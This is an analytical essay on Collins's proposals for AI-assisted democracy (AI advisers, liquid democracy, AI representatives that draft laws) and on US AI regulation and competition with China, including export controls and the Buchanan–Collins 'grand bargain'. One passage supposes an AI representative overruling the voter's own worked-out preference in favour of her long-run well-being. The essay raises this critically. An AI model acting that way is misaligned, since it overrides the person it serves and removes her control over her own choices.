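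Even with good advice, our voter has to turn a detailed opinion into a choice between candidates. Collins's next design would let her vote more often and on particular laws, so she could support the school budget and oppose a tax rise in the same week. The Martians would vote at secure machines as common as cash machines, with paper and electronic audits and no connection to the public internet. They could also hand their votes to someone they trust and take them back at any time, which is called liquid democracy. Our voter might let a neighbour vote for her on transport and still vote on schools herself.

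Collins doubts that people would enjoy all this participation, and quotes a line attributed to Oscar Wilde about socialism taking up too many evenings. Delegation would reduce the work. But the people who take part in optional politics tend to be wealthier and whiter than average, and more opportunities to participate could widen that gap. He suggests paying people to participate, or weighting the responses as pollsters do. Weighting would make the totals more representative, but some people's votes would count for more than others', which is hard to reconcile with the principle of one person, one vote.

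Holding more votes would also give campaigners more chances to influence voters. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, a January 2026 essay in the Journal of Democracy, Altman describes political groups that already use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. The journal quotes Altman's warning of a system "more plebiscitary than deliberative". An AI adviser might help voters resist such campaigns, but only if they trust it and make the effort to consult it.

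Voting on personal devices would be the most convenient option, but security rules it out for now. Collins says that internet voting is almost certainly a bad idea with current technology, though he imagines that Martians might one day vote this way. Scientists whose letter the security expert Bruce Schneier published in *Internet Voting is Too Insecure for Use in Elections* are more pessimistic. They think no known or foreseeable technology can make internet voting secure. The dedicated machines don't depend on solving that problem.

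#### An AI representative

Even if people vote often, someone else still decides which options they vote on. Collins's most radical design gives every voter an AI representative that helps write the law. If our voter would give up a tax cut to pay for teachers but wouldn't pay higher taxes, her representative would negotiate on that basis with everyone else's over the wording of a school-funding bill. It would then explain the result to her and tell her later if the forecasts turned out wrong. Human legislators might remain to sign bills and veto bad ones, or they might be eliminated.

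A Brazilian legislator secretly used a chatbot to write a bill that passed, according to *Second Interdisciplinary Workshop on Reimagining Democracy*, Schneier's notes on a meeting in December 2023. Schneier (2025), in *Reimagining Democracy*, does not expect AI legislators soon, but asks whether human legislators will accept AI-written laws with far more detail than they would normally write. Such laws would presumably leave fewer decisions to government agencies, but they would not give citizens more control unless someone connected the drafting to what citizens want.

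Making that connection requires a rule for combining people's preferences. Suppose our voter is one of five residents choosing a change in the yearly school tax. She wants no change, another resident wants a $200 cut, and the other three want increases of $100, $200 and $900. This invented example shows what three rules would do, and what would happen if the representative of the resident who wants the $900 increase exaggerated.

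| Rule | Honest preferences | Last resident claims to want a $1,900 rise |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the median voter | $100 rise | $100 rise |
| Maximise average welfare | $200 rise | $400 rise |
| Change only what everyone agrees to change | No change | No change |

The second row assumes that each person's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the amount chosen and the amount they want, so the best choice is the average of the five amounts. Averaging takes strong feelings into account but gives people a reason to exaggerate. Exaggerating has little effect on the median, but the median also ignores how strongly people feel. Requiring unanimity suits our voter this time, but it would protect a bad policy just as well as a good one. Collins says that no rule can satisfy every reasonable demand and that people on Earth vote anyway. That is true, but they can usually see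 which rule they are using.

He also says the system could guarantee every voter equal bargaining power. This is hard to reconcile with his observation that the more often people give it input, the better it can take their interests into account, since it would represent people who give little input less accurately. The system could close this gap by monitoring people instead of relying on their input. Collins mentions location records that show whether a bike lane improved someone's commute, and sleep data that shows how much a building site disturbs them. He calls this "invasive and terrifying". Encryption and related methods could let a system use such data without exposing it, but he didn't think they were ready for wide use.

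He also warns that these systems could become central points of failure. The danger is worse than an ordinary data breach, because a government that seized the system would have a detailed record of what every citizen thinks. That record could help it bring about the autocratic lock-in the system was meant to prevent.

It would also be hard for the voter to check her representative's work. Collins suggests the representative could read classified documents and decide as she would have if she had seen them, but in those cases she couldn't review its reasons. Collins also asks whether it should follow her immediate desires or her long-run well-being. If it decided that she would be happier in ten years with higher taxes and smaller classes, it might overrule the preference she spent an evening working out.

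At the December 2023 workshop, Collins discussed a related choice in law between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, is easy to apply consistently but crude, while a standard, such as a ban on reckless driving, allows for circumstances but leaves more to judgement. He suggested that machine learning might offer more consistency and more nuance, because it can learn things people know but can't put into words. He added that most people don't understand the tax code, though in theory they could. In the discussion afterwards, Landemore objected that people must be able to understand the law, because ignorance of it is no excuse. Collins replied that citizens could supply the judgements that define the system's values, and that he wasn't sure the result would be harder for most people to follow. He has a point about ordinary readers, but an accountant can find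 the tax clause that applies to a client, and a lawyer can dispute it in court. A law stored in a neural network would need some equivalent to be fair to the people living under it.

### Forming preferences together

Schneier had a more basic objection to AI representatives, even though Collins cites him as having outlined similar proposals. According to his workshop notes, Schneier argued that people form their political preferences by taking part in democracy, rather than already having them for someone to discover, so AI systems probably shouldn't vote for us. Deb Roy of MIT added that making sense of the world, even imperfectly, is itself a democratic act.

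Collins had accepted much of this in his essay. He calls the view of democracy as adding up preferences incomplete at best, and says a platform that deals only with isolated individuals misses something. The AI adviser he describes also assumes that people's views change as they think. But our voter would do that thinking with a machine, and would never have to face the retired neighbour who can't afford a higher tax bill or explain to him why the school needs the money. Talking to him might change her mind in a way that a summary of his preferences would not, and it might change his too.

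His fourth design tries to bring people back together. AI would translate between languages, rephrase arguments in terms familiar to other people, check facts during a discussion and look for common ground. The Habermas Machine does part of this, and so does Pol.is, a platform that groups people's statements to find where they agree. In a pilot Paul Gölz described at the workshop, researchers surveyed 100 Americans about how chatbots should adapt to their users, and used AI to produce five statements that covered the range of opinion. Of 100 new participants, 75% felt that the statements represented them perfectly, and another 18% felt mostly represented. The pilot is an encouraging sign that AI can summarise opinion, but the participants did not have to agree on one policy or live with the result.

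Schneier's objection applies less to AI-assisted discussion than to the representative, because citizens still do the arguing. Such discussion is also less able to replace existing institutions, since someone must still turn it into law. Collins hopes that combining all four designs would make politics feel like a continuing conversation, closer to a club or a group of friends than to an election.

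The historian Jill Lepore takes a very different view of the automation of politics, arguing in her 2026 book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* that people must resist rule by automated systems or risk the destruction of democracy and the natural world. According to a review in Shelf Awareness (2026), she recognises the good that AI can do but calls recent technology's effects on political discourse and representative democracy "almost wholly malign". She blames a very small number of powerful technology magnates. In an interview introduced by Hedges (2026), she connects them with the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century and with the science fiction that shaped their views.

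Lepore's history doesn't show that every political use of AI must end this way, and an adviser that people can ignore is very different from rule by machine. Her argument is much stronger against a system that writes laws, because whoever trains it could influence every law it writes. Collins's essay says little about who would train such a system. At the workshop he remarked that many fears about AI depend on who controls it, and he found the idea of public AI powerful. Public ownership would take control of the system away from Lepore's magnates, but citizens would then have to prevent the government it was supposed to guide from controlling it.

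## AI regulation and competition with China

Collins's designs for a government on Mars assume AI that people can trust. In his 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris, given between his two White House posts, he also discussed how governments might regulate the AI that companies were already building. He and Ben Buchanan have since written an article and a book about how the United States should compete with China.

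### Measures with broad support

Collins wanted laboratories and officials to talk to one another more. He also wanted public money for research on safety and ethics, from preventing extinction to reducing discrimination by existing systems, because the market alone would not pay for enough of it.

Collins thought a clearer system of standards and testing was "as close to a no-brainer as you can get". Cars have to meet legal requirements before people can drive them on the road, but in 2023 ordinary users had almost no trusted guide to when an AI system was safe to use. He was open to binding rules, official guidance, independent certificates or something like a nutrition label. His example of useful guidance was the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The head of compliance at a mid-sized company might search for AI ethics and find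 a thousand papers, some about users' responsibilities and some about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. The framework gave that person a list to work through. He warned that if private bodies did the certifying, someone would have to make sure the industry didn't control them.

Collins agreed with Wiblin that strong cybersecurity for advanced models and easier immigration for skilled workers would both appeal to many groups, though he admitted that immigration might also speed up AI research. He added privacy-preserving machine learning to the list, which lets people train or examine a model without seeing sensitive data. Hospitals could help train a system to detect tumours without handing over their patients' scans, and an inspector could check the size of a company's training run without collecting any other information about it.

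Wiblin then raised the question of consent, saying that about 10,000 scientists were working on AI, many expecting to transform the world, and nobody had asked a subsistence farmer in Mozambique what he thought. Collins agreed, and said that even the most competent technocrats should consult the public. The Collective Intelligence Project had begun to do this with "alignment assemblies", which asked groups of people what worried them about AI. Wiblin suggested paying 100 or 1,000 randomly chosen people to study the subject full time for months or years. Collins liked the idea. He thought most people could judge how much they would value a possible future, and mainly needed help working out which policies would lead to it.

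Neither man said what should happen if such a jury told the laboratories to stop. Collins has criticised opinion polls because they bind nobody, which is also true of an assembly whose advice a company can ignore.

He had a similar reservation about the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He liked it very much, but it placed no legal duty on anyone who makes AI, and he expected the law would eventually need to enforce its aims. He also noted that it covered everyday harms from existing systems and barely addressed how to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought the same was true of the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. He had seen no definite sign that the Act would discourage innovation, but said he didn't know it well.

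### Safety against openness

Other policies involve trade-offs. Collins said that someone who is very worried about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) will want a few developers working closely with the government. Someone less worried will care more about open research, competition and small companies' access to the best models. Collins had worked both at DeepMind, where people wanted to publish, and in government, where "the cooler your work is, the less you can tell people about it".

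Wiblin thought the disagreement came down to probabilities. If the chance of extinction is one in two, that means 4 billion expected deaths, and competition law looks minor by comparison. If it is one in 10,000, he thought it made sense to prioritise openness and speed. But even that chance means 800,000 expected deaths, which is still a serious risk. Judging a restriction also requires an estimate of how much it would reduce the risk and what people would lose by it.

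Collins compared the debate over AI regulation to the American argument over guns. Almost nobody thinks that private citizens should be able to buy hydrogen bombs or that kitchen knives should be banned, so the argument is about where to draw the line. But there is plenty of data on gun deaths and none on human extinction. Wiblin mentioned a study in which forecasters and AI experts discussed the risk at length and still didn't converge. Collins suggested that safety tests everyone accepted might provide some shared evidence.

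He also criticised some people who focus on existential risk for a "totalising" attitude, in which a small reduction in the risk outweighs everything else. He called himself a bit of a pluralist. People have often believed they were inventing the most important thing ever, and he thought the world would be much worse if society had set its other values aside each time. This is a good reason to start with a low estimate of the danger, but it doesn't help us decide how far to raise the estimate when a model shows a dangerous ability. Collins accepted that people would have to keep revising their views as evidence came in.

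He thought the same community did excellent work, but that most of its conflict with AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination, was counterproductive. Both groups would gain from a larger research budget. A citizens' assembly could help decide how to divide the money, which might make the result easier for the losing side to accept.

### China in the 2023 interview

Collins told Wiblin that the United States was in some ways in an AI arms race with China. The two countries led the field, and people in both argued that slowing down would let the other win. But private laboratories did most of the work, much of it in the open, and Western laboratories worried more about one another than about Chinese competitors. American and Chinese researchers were also each other's most frequent foreign collaborators.

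Collins complained that news coverage swung between treating China's rise as inevitable and treating its centralised system as bound to fail. He particularly disliked the idea that China can copy but not innovate. Chinese researchers published more AI papers than Americans did, and had recently overtaken them even among the most-cited 1% of papers. Western laboratories led in large language models, but he thought Chinese laboratories could catch up quickly, because so much of the research was public and progress had come to depend more on engineering, where the Chinese had more staff. In December 2026 the best downloadable models were Chinese, some months behind the leading American models.

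Collins also rejected the view that Chinese companies simply take orders from the state. He said they compete fiercely and often have different goals from the government's. He called Western reporting on China's social credit system "almost total nonsense". But he acknowledged the repression, pointing out that China had spent more on internal security than on defence for several years.

Collins cited Jeffrey Ding, a researcher on Chinese AI, who distinguishes innovation from diffusion, the spread of a technology after its invention. According to Collins, Ding thinks China is relatively better at innovation and worse at diffusion, while diffusion is a big American strength. Diffusion can take decades. When factories electrified, owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. Most of the gains came when they redesigned their factories so that, for example, one broken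 machine no longer stopped all the others. A country could therefore build the best AI and still benefit less from it than a rival that reorganised faster.

Others agree that diffusion matters but are less sure that America is ahead. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology told GZERO Media (2025) that China was using AI in factories and medicine while American companies raced to build general intelligence. Sebastian Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026), also thinks the race may depend on which country uses AI across its economy. Neither man measures how far AI has spread in either country, so their remarks don't refute Ding.

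### The AI Grand Bargain

By late 2025, Collins was writing about competition with China more urgently. In *The AI Grand Bargain*, an article in the November/December issue of Foreign Affairs, Buchanan and Collins (2025) argue that American companies cannot stay ahead of China by themselves for much longer. The companies have plenty of money, but they depend on the government for electricity, foreign talent and protection from spies. Buchanan and Collins argue that, in return, the companies should help the security agencies adopt AI and work with officials on testing it.

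The AI company Anthropic estimated that American AI would need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses. Data centres could use up to 12% of the country's electricity by then, yet the United States added almost no net generating capacity between 2005 and 2020. Buchanan and Collins want companies to pay for new power plants and the government to shorten the delays in approving them and connecting them to the grid. Otherwise, companies may build data centres in places such as the Gulf, where a host government could shut them down if it were unhappy.

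China produces more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and in some months it has added over 90 gigawatts of clean capacity. The article compares this with the 50 gigawatts that American AI needs. That comparison overstates China's advantage, because capacity is the most a plant can produce, and solar and wind farms average far less. But American companies do face a power shortage. The article quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who called power the "single biggest constraint" on AI progress.

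On immigration, the article cites a Georgetown University study, which found that 70% of top US-based AI researchers between 2010 and 2021 were born abroad. Immigrants also co-founded 65% of the leading American AI companies. Buchanan and Collins contrast this with the $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which many skilled workers use, that the Trump administration announced in September 2025. The figures show how much American AI depends on immigrants, but they do not measure how many immigrants the fee would deter.

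Spies are after chip designs and, above all, model weights, the numbers that encode a trained model. Whoever steals the weights gets the model without paying to train it. Buchanan and Collins want the government to warn companies about foreign hackers and help them vet foreign recruits. But better protection for the weights would not stop adversaries from learning from models that companies have released to the public, a risk Elbaum (2026) warns about in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*.

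#### What the companies owe

Buchanan and Collins use the example of the tank to illustrate the companies' side of the bargain. Britain and France invented it in the First World War, but Germany mastered it first, and Britain and France suffered for it in the Second. Buchanan and Collins want engineers from AI companies to help the armed forces and intelligence agencies avoid the same mistake.

The article also calls for more testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The center had already worked with Anthropic and the Department of Energy to check whether models had dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons. This testing was voluntary. In 2023 Collins had welcomed safety commitments from companies but warned that many corporate pledges look worse on closer inspection. The article discusses little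 of what should happen if a company breaks its commitments. The government has since taken more interest in testing. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China #3* lists a June 2026 executive order on access to models before their release. The bills before Congress would let a federal regulator block dangerous models.

Buchanan and Collins took their outline for military cooperation from Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, which directed the government to use more AI for national security, with strict guardrails against human rights abuses and domestic surveillance. They call these protections essential to earning the trust of developers and the public. Trump had left the memorandum in place when they wrote, but he rescinded and replaced it in June 2026, so their bargain can no longer rely on those guardrails.

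A bargain also requires that each side be able to refuse. In 2023 Collins discussed the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct companies to do particular work. He remembered reading that the act probably couldn't force AI companies to do certain kinds of research or stop them from doing others. The Cognitive Revolution lists an NPR report that the Pentagon had threatened to use the act against Anthropic, and calls the threat "America's own civil-military fusion". A company that expects such threats has less reason to let officials in voluntarily.

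The article ends by comparing AI to American railways in the nineteenth century. Private companies did most of the planning and building, while the government organised permits and set safety requirements, including for air brakes and car couplings. But this comparison supports stricter rules than the article proposes. Congress made air brakes and automatic couplers compulsory in 1893, after many railway workers had died or lost limbs coupling cars by hand.

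Buchanan discloses in the article that he advises AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic, the source of the 50-gigawatt estimate, would benefit from cheaper power and weaker Chinese competitors. The article lists no business interest for Collins, and it isn't clear whether his AI research start-up existed at the time. An estimate from a source that didn't hope to use the electricity would be more persuasive, though these interests don't make the argument wrong.

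### Export controls on chips

In the article, Buchanan and Collins are most confident about export controls, legal limits on foreign sales, in this case of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. They say China's one "devastating disadvantage" is that it can't make such chips in large quantities. The controls began in Trump's first term, and Biden greatly expanded them. In April 2025 Trump cut China off from some newer chips, then reversed the decision in July after heavy lobbying by the industry. Buchanan and Collins predict that such reversals will almost certainly speed up Chinese AI.

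Collins had been more cautious in 2023. He said he had once expected the American lead in chips to be hard to defend, but changed his mind as he learned how precise the manufacturing has to be. He still thought China might catch up, or that a new kind of computing might make today's supply chain matter less. He also said that a country without the best chips can often use more of the ordinary ones and pay for the extra electricity. When the United States stopped Intel from selling China its Xeon chips for supercomputers, China built an equally good supercomputer with its own chips. Even so, Collins thought raising an adversary's costs was useful.

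This is in some tension with the article's figures on electricity. If worse chips mainly mean higher power bills, China can afford them better than most countries, because it has more than twice America's electricity. The controls would then work mainly by limiting how many useful chips China can get. The 2026 examples that The Cognitive Revolution lists are consistent with this. The Chinese company Meituan trained its LongCat model on domestic chips, while a chip shortage led the service behind another Chinese model, Kimi K3, to suspend new paid sign-ups. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that controls may do more to limit how many customers a Chinese company can serve than to stop it from training a model.

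Political support for the controls has also weakened. In 2023 Collins hoped AI might escape partisan conflict because competition with China was one of the few things both American parties cared about. Two years later, he and Buchanan complained that the administration was dismantling the consensus on chips and that energy policy "fell prey to politics".

### The Bitter Struggle and the change since 2023

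The two men extend the argument in their book, *The Bitter Struggle*. According to its publisher, Penguin Random House, the book argues that the United States and its allies "cannot afford to lose" the contest over AI, and that "a million chips can matter more than a million troops". The publisher says it will include scenes from the Situation Room, where cabinet secretaries debated how to limit China's access to the technology. The publisher also says that democracies have to deploy AI as well as invent it, and that they are so far failing to deploy it. Collins sounded more confident in 2023 about America's strength in diffusion. The two views are compatible if American businesses adopt AI quickly and the government doesn't, which is roughly the 2025 article's point about the security agencies.

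Buchanan appeared without Collins on GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* (2026) to discuss the contest, four days after the book's scheduled publication. Topics included the growing risks of AI and how democracies can compete without giving up their values.

The table compares what Collins said by himself with what he later wrote with Buchanan.

| Subject | Collins, 2023 | Buchanan and Collins, 2025 |
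|---|---|---|
| China | A competitor, and perhaps a partner on safety | A competitor that America must stay ahead of |
| Chinese AI companies | Often at odds with the government | Part of an industry "fused" with the security services |
| Public consultation | Necessary even for good technocrats | A brief mention of civil society |
| Open research | Valuable, but in tension with security | Little discussion; companies should protect their secrets |
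| Skilled immigration | Close to a "no-brainer" | Essential to America's lead |

The emphasis clearly changed, especially on China and the public, but it is harder to say how much Collins's own opinions changed. Buchanan may have written the more hawkish passages, and Collins had since spent time at the National Security Council, where he probably saw intelligence that he couldn't discuss. He had also advised safety researchers in 2023 to appeal to officials' worries about China, and an article in Foreign Affairs is a natural place to follow that advice. He had previously associated close cooperation between the government and a few large companies with people who were very worried about existential risk, but he now recommended something similar mainly to compete with China.

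### Racing or negotiating

The article does not propose a safety agreement with China. People who want one, or who want America to slow down unilaterally, can argue that winning the race would not make a dangerous system safe. Harris told GZERO Media that America beat China to social media and that this made America "radically weaker". He thinks the real race is to apply and govern technology well. Wiblin argued in 2023 that if a model could give one country a decisive advantage, the other would probably steal it, so the winner of the race might end up arming its rival. Collins agreed that this was a huge concern.

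Buchanan and Collins can answer that restraint by one side would let the other set the rules, and that China might build censorship into global standards. They also say that if one person with an AI system could cause a catastrophe, the government would have to consider sweeping regulation, even if it slowed innovation. A comfortable lead would make that easier, because America could slow down without falling behind. But the government would have to be willing to give up some of that lead, and officials who have spent years defending it may not be.

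An AI agreement between the United States and China would need inspections because neither side would trust the other to keep it. That distrust is also the usual objection to making one. At the 2026 Munich Security Conference, Ian Bremmer said there was "literally zero trust" between the two countries on AI, according to GZERO Media's *Ian Bremmer*. In 2023 Collins thought China's interest in regulating its own AI might be a basis for coordination, though he suspected that some of those rules were really about censorship. The privacy-preserving tools he recommended could one day let inspectors check the size of a training run without learning a company's secrets. These tools would not reveal data centres hidden by a government, so an agreement would also need a way to track chips.

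The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. The Cognitive Revolution refers to talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent around Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026. Export controls could help such talks by giving America something to offer, or hurt them by convincing China that America only wants to hold it back. Buchanan and Collins don't discuss this question in their article or say how large a lead would be enough.
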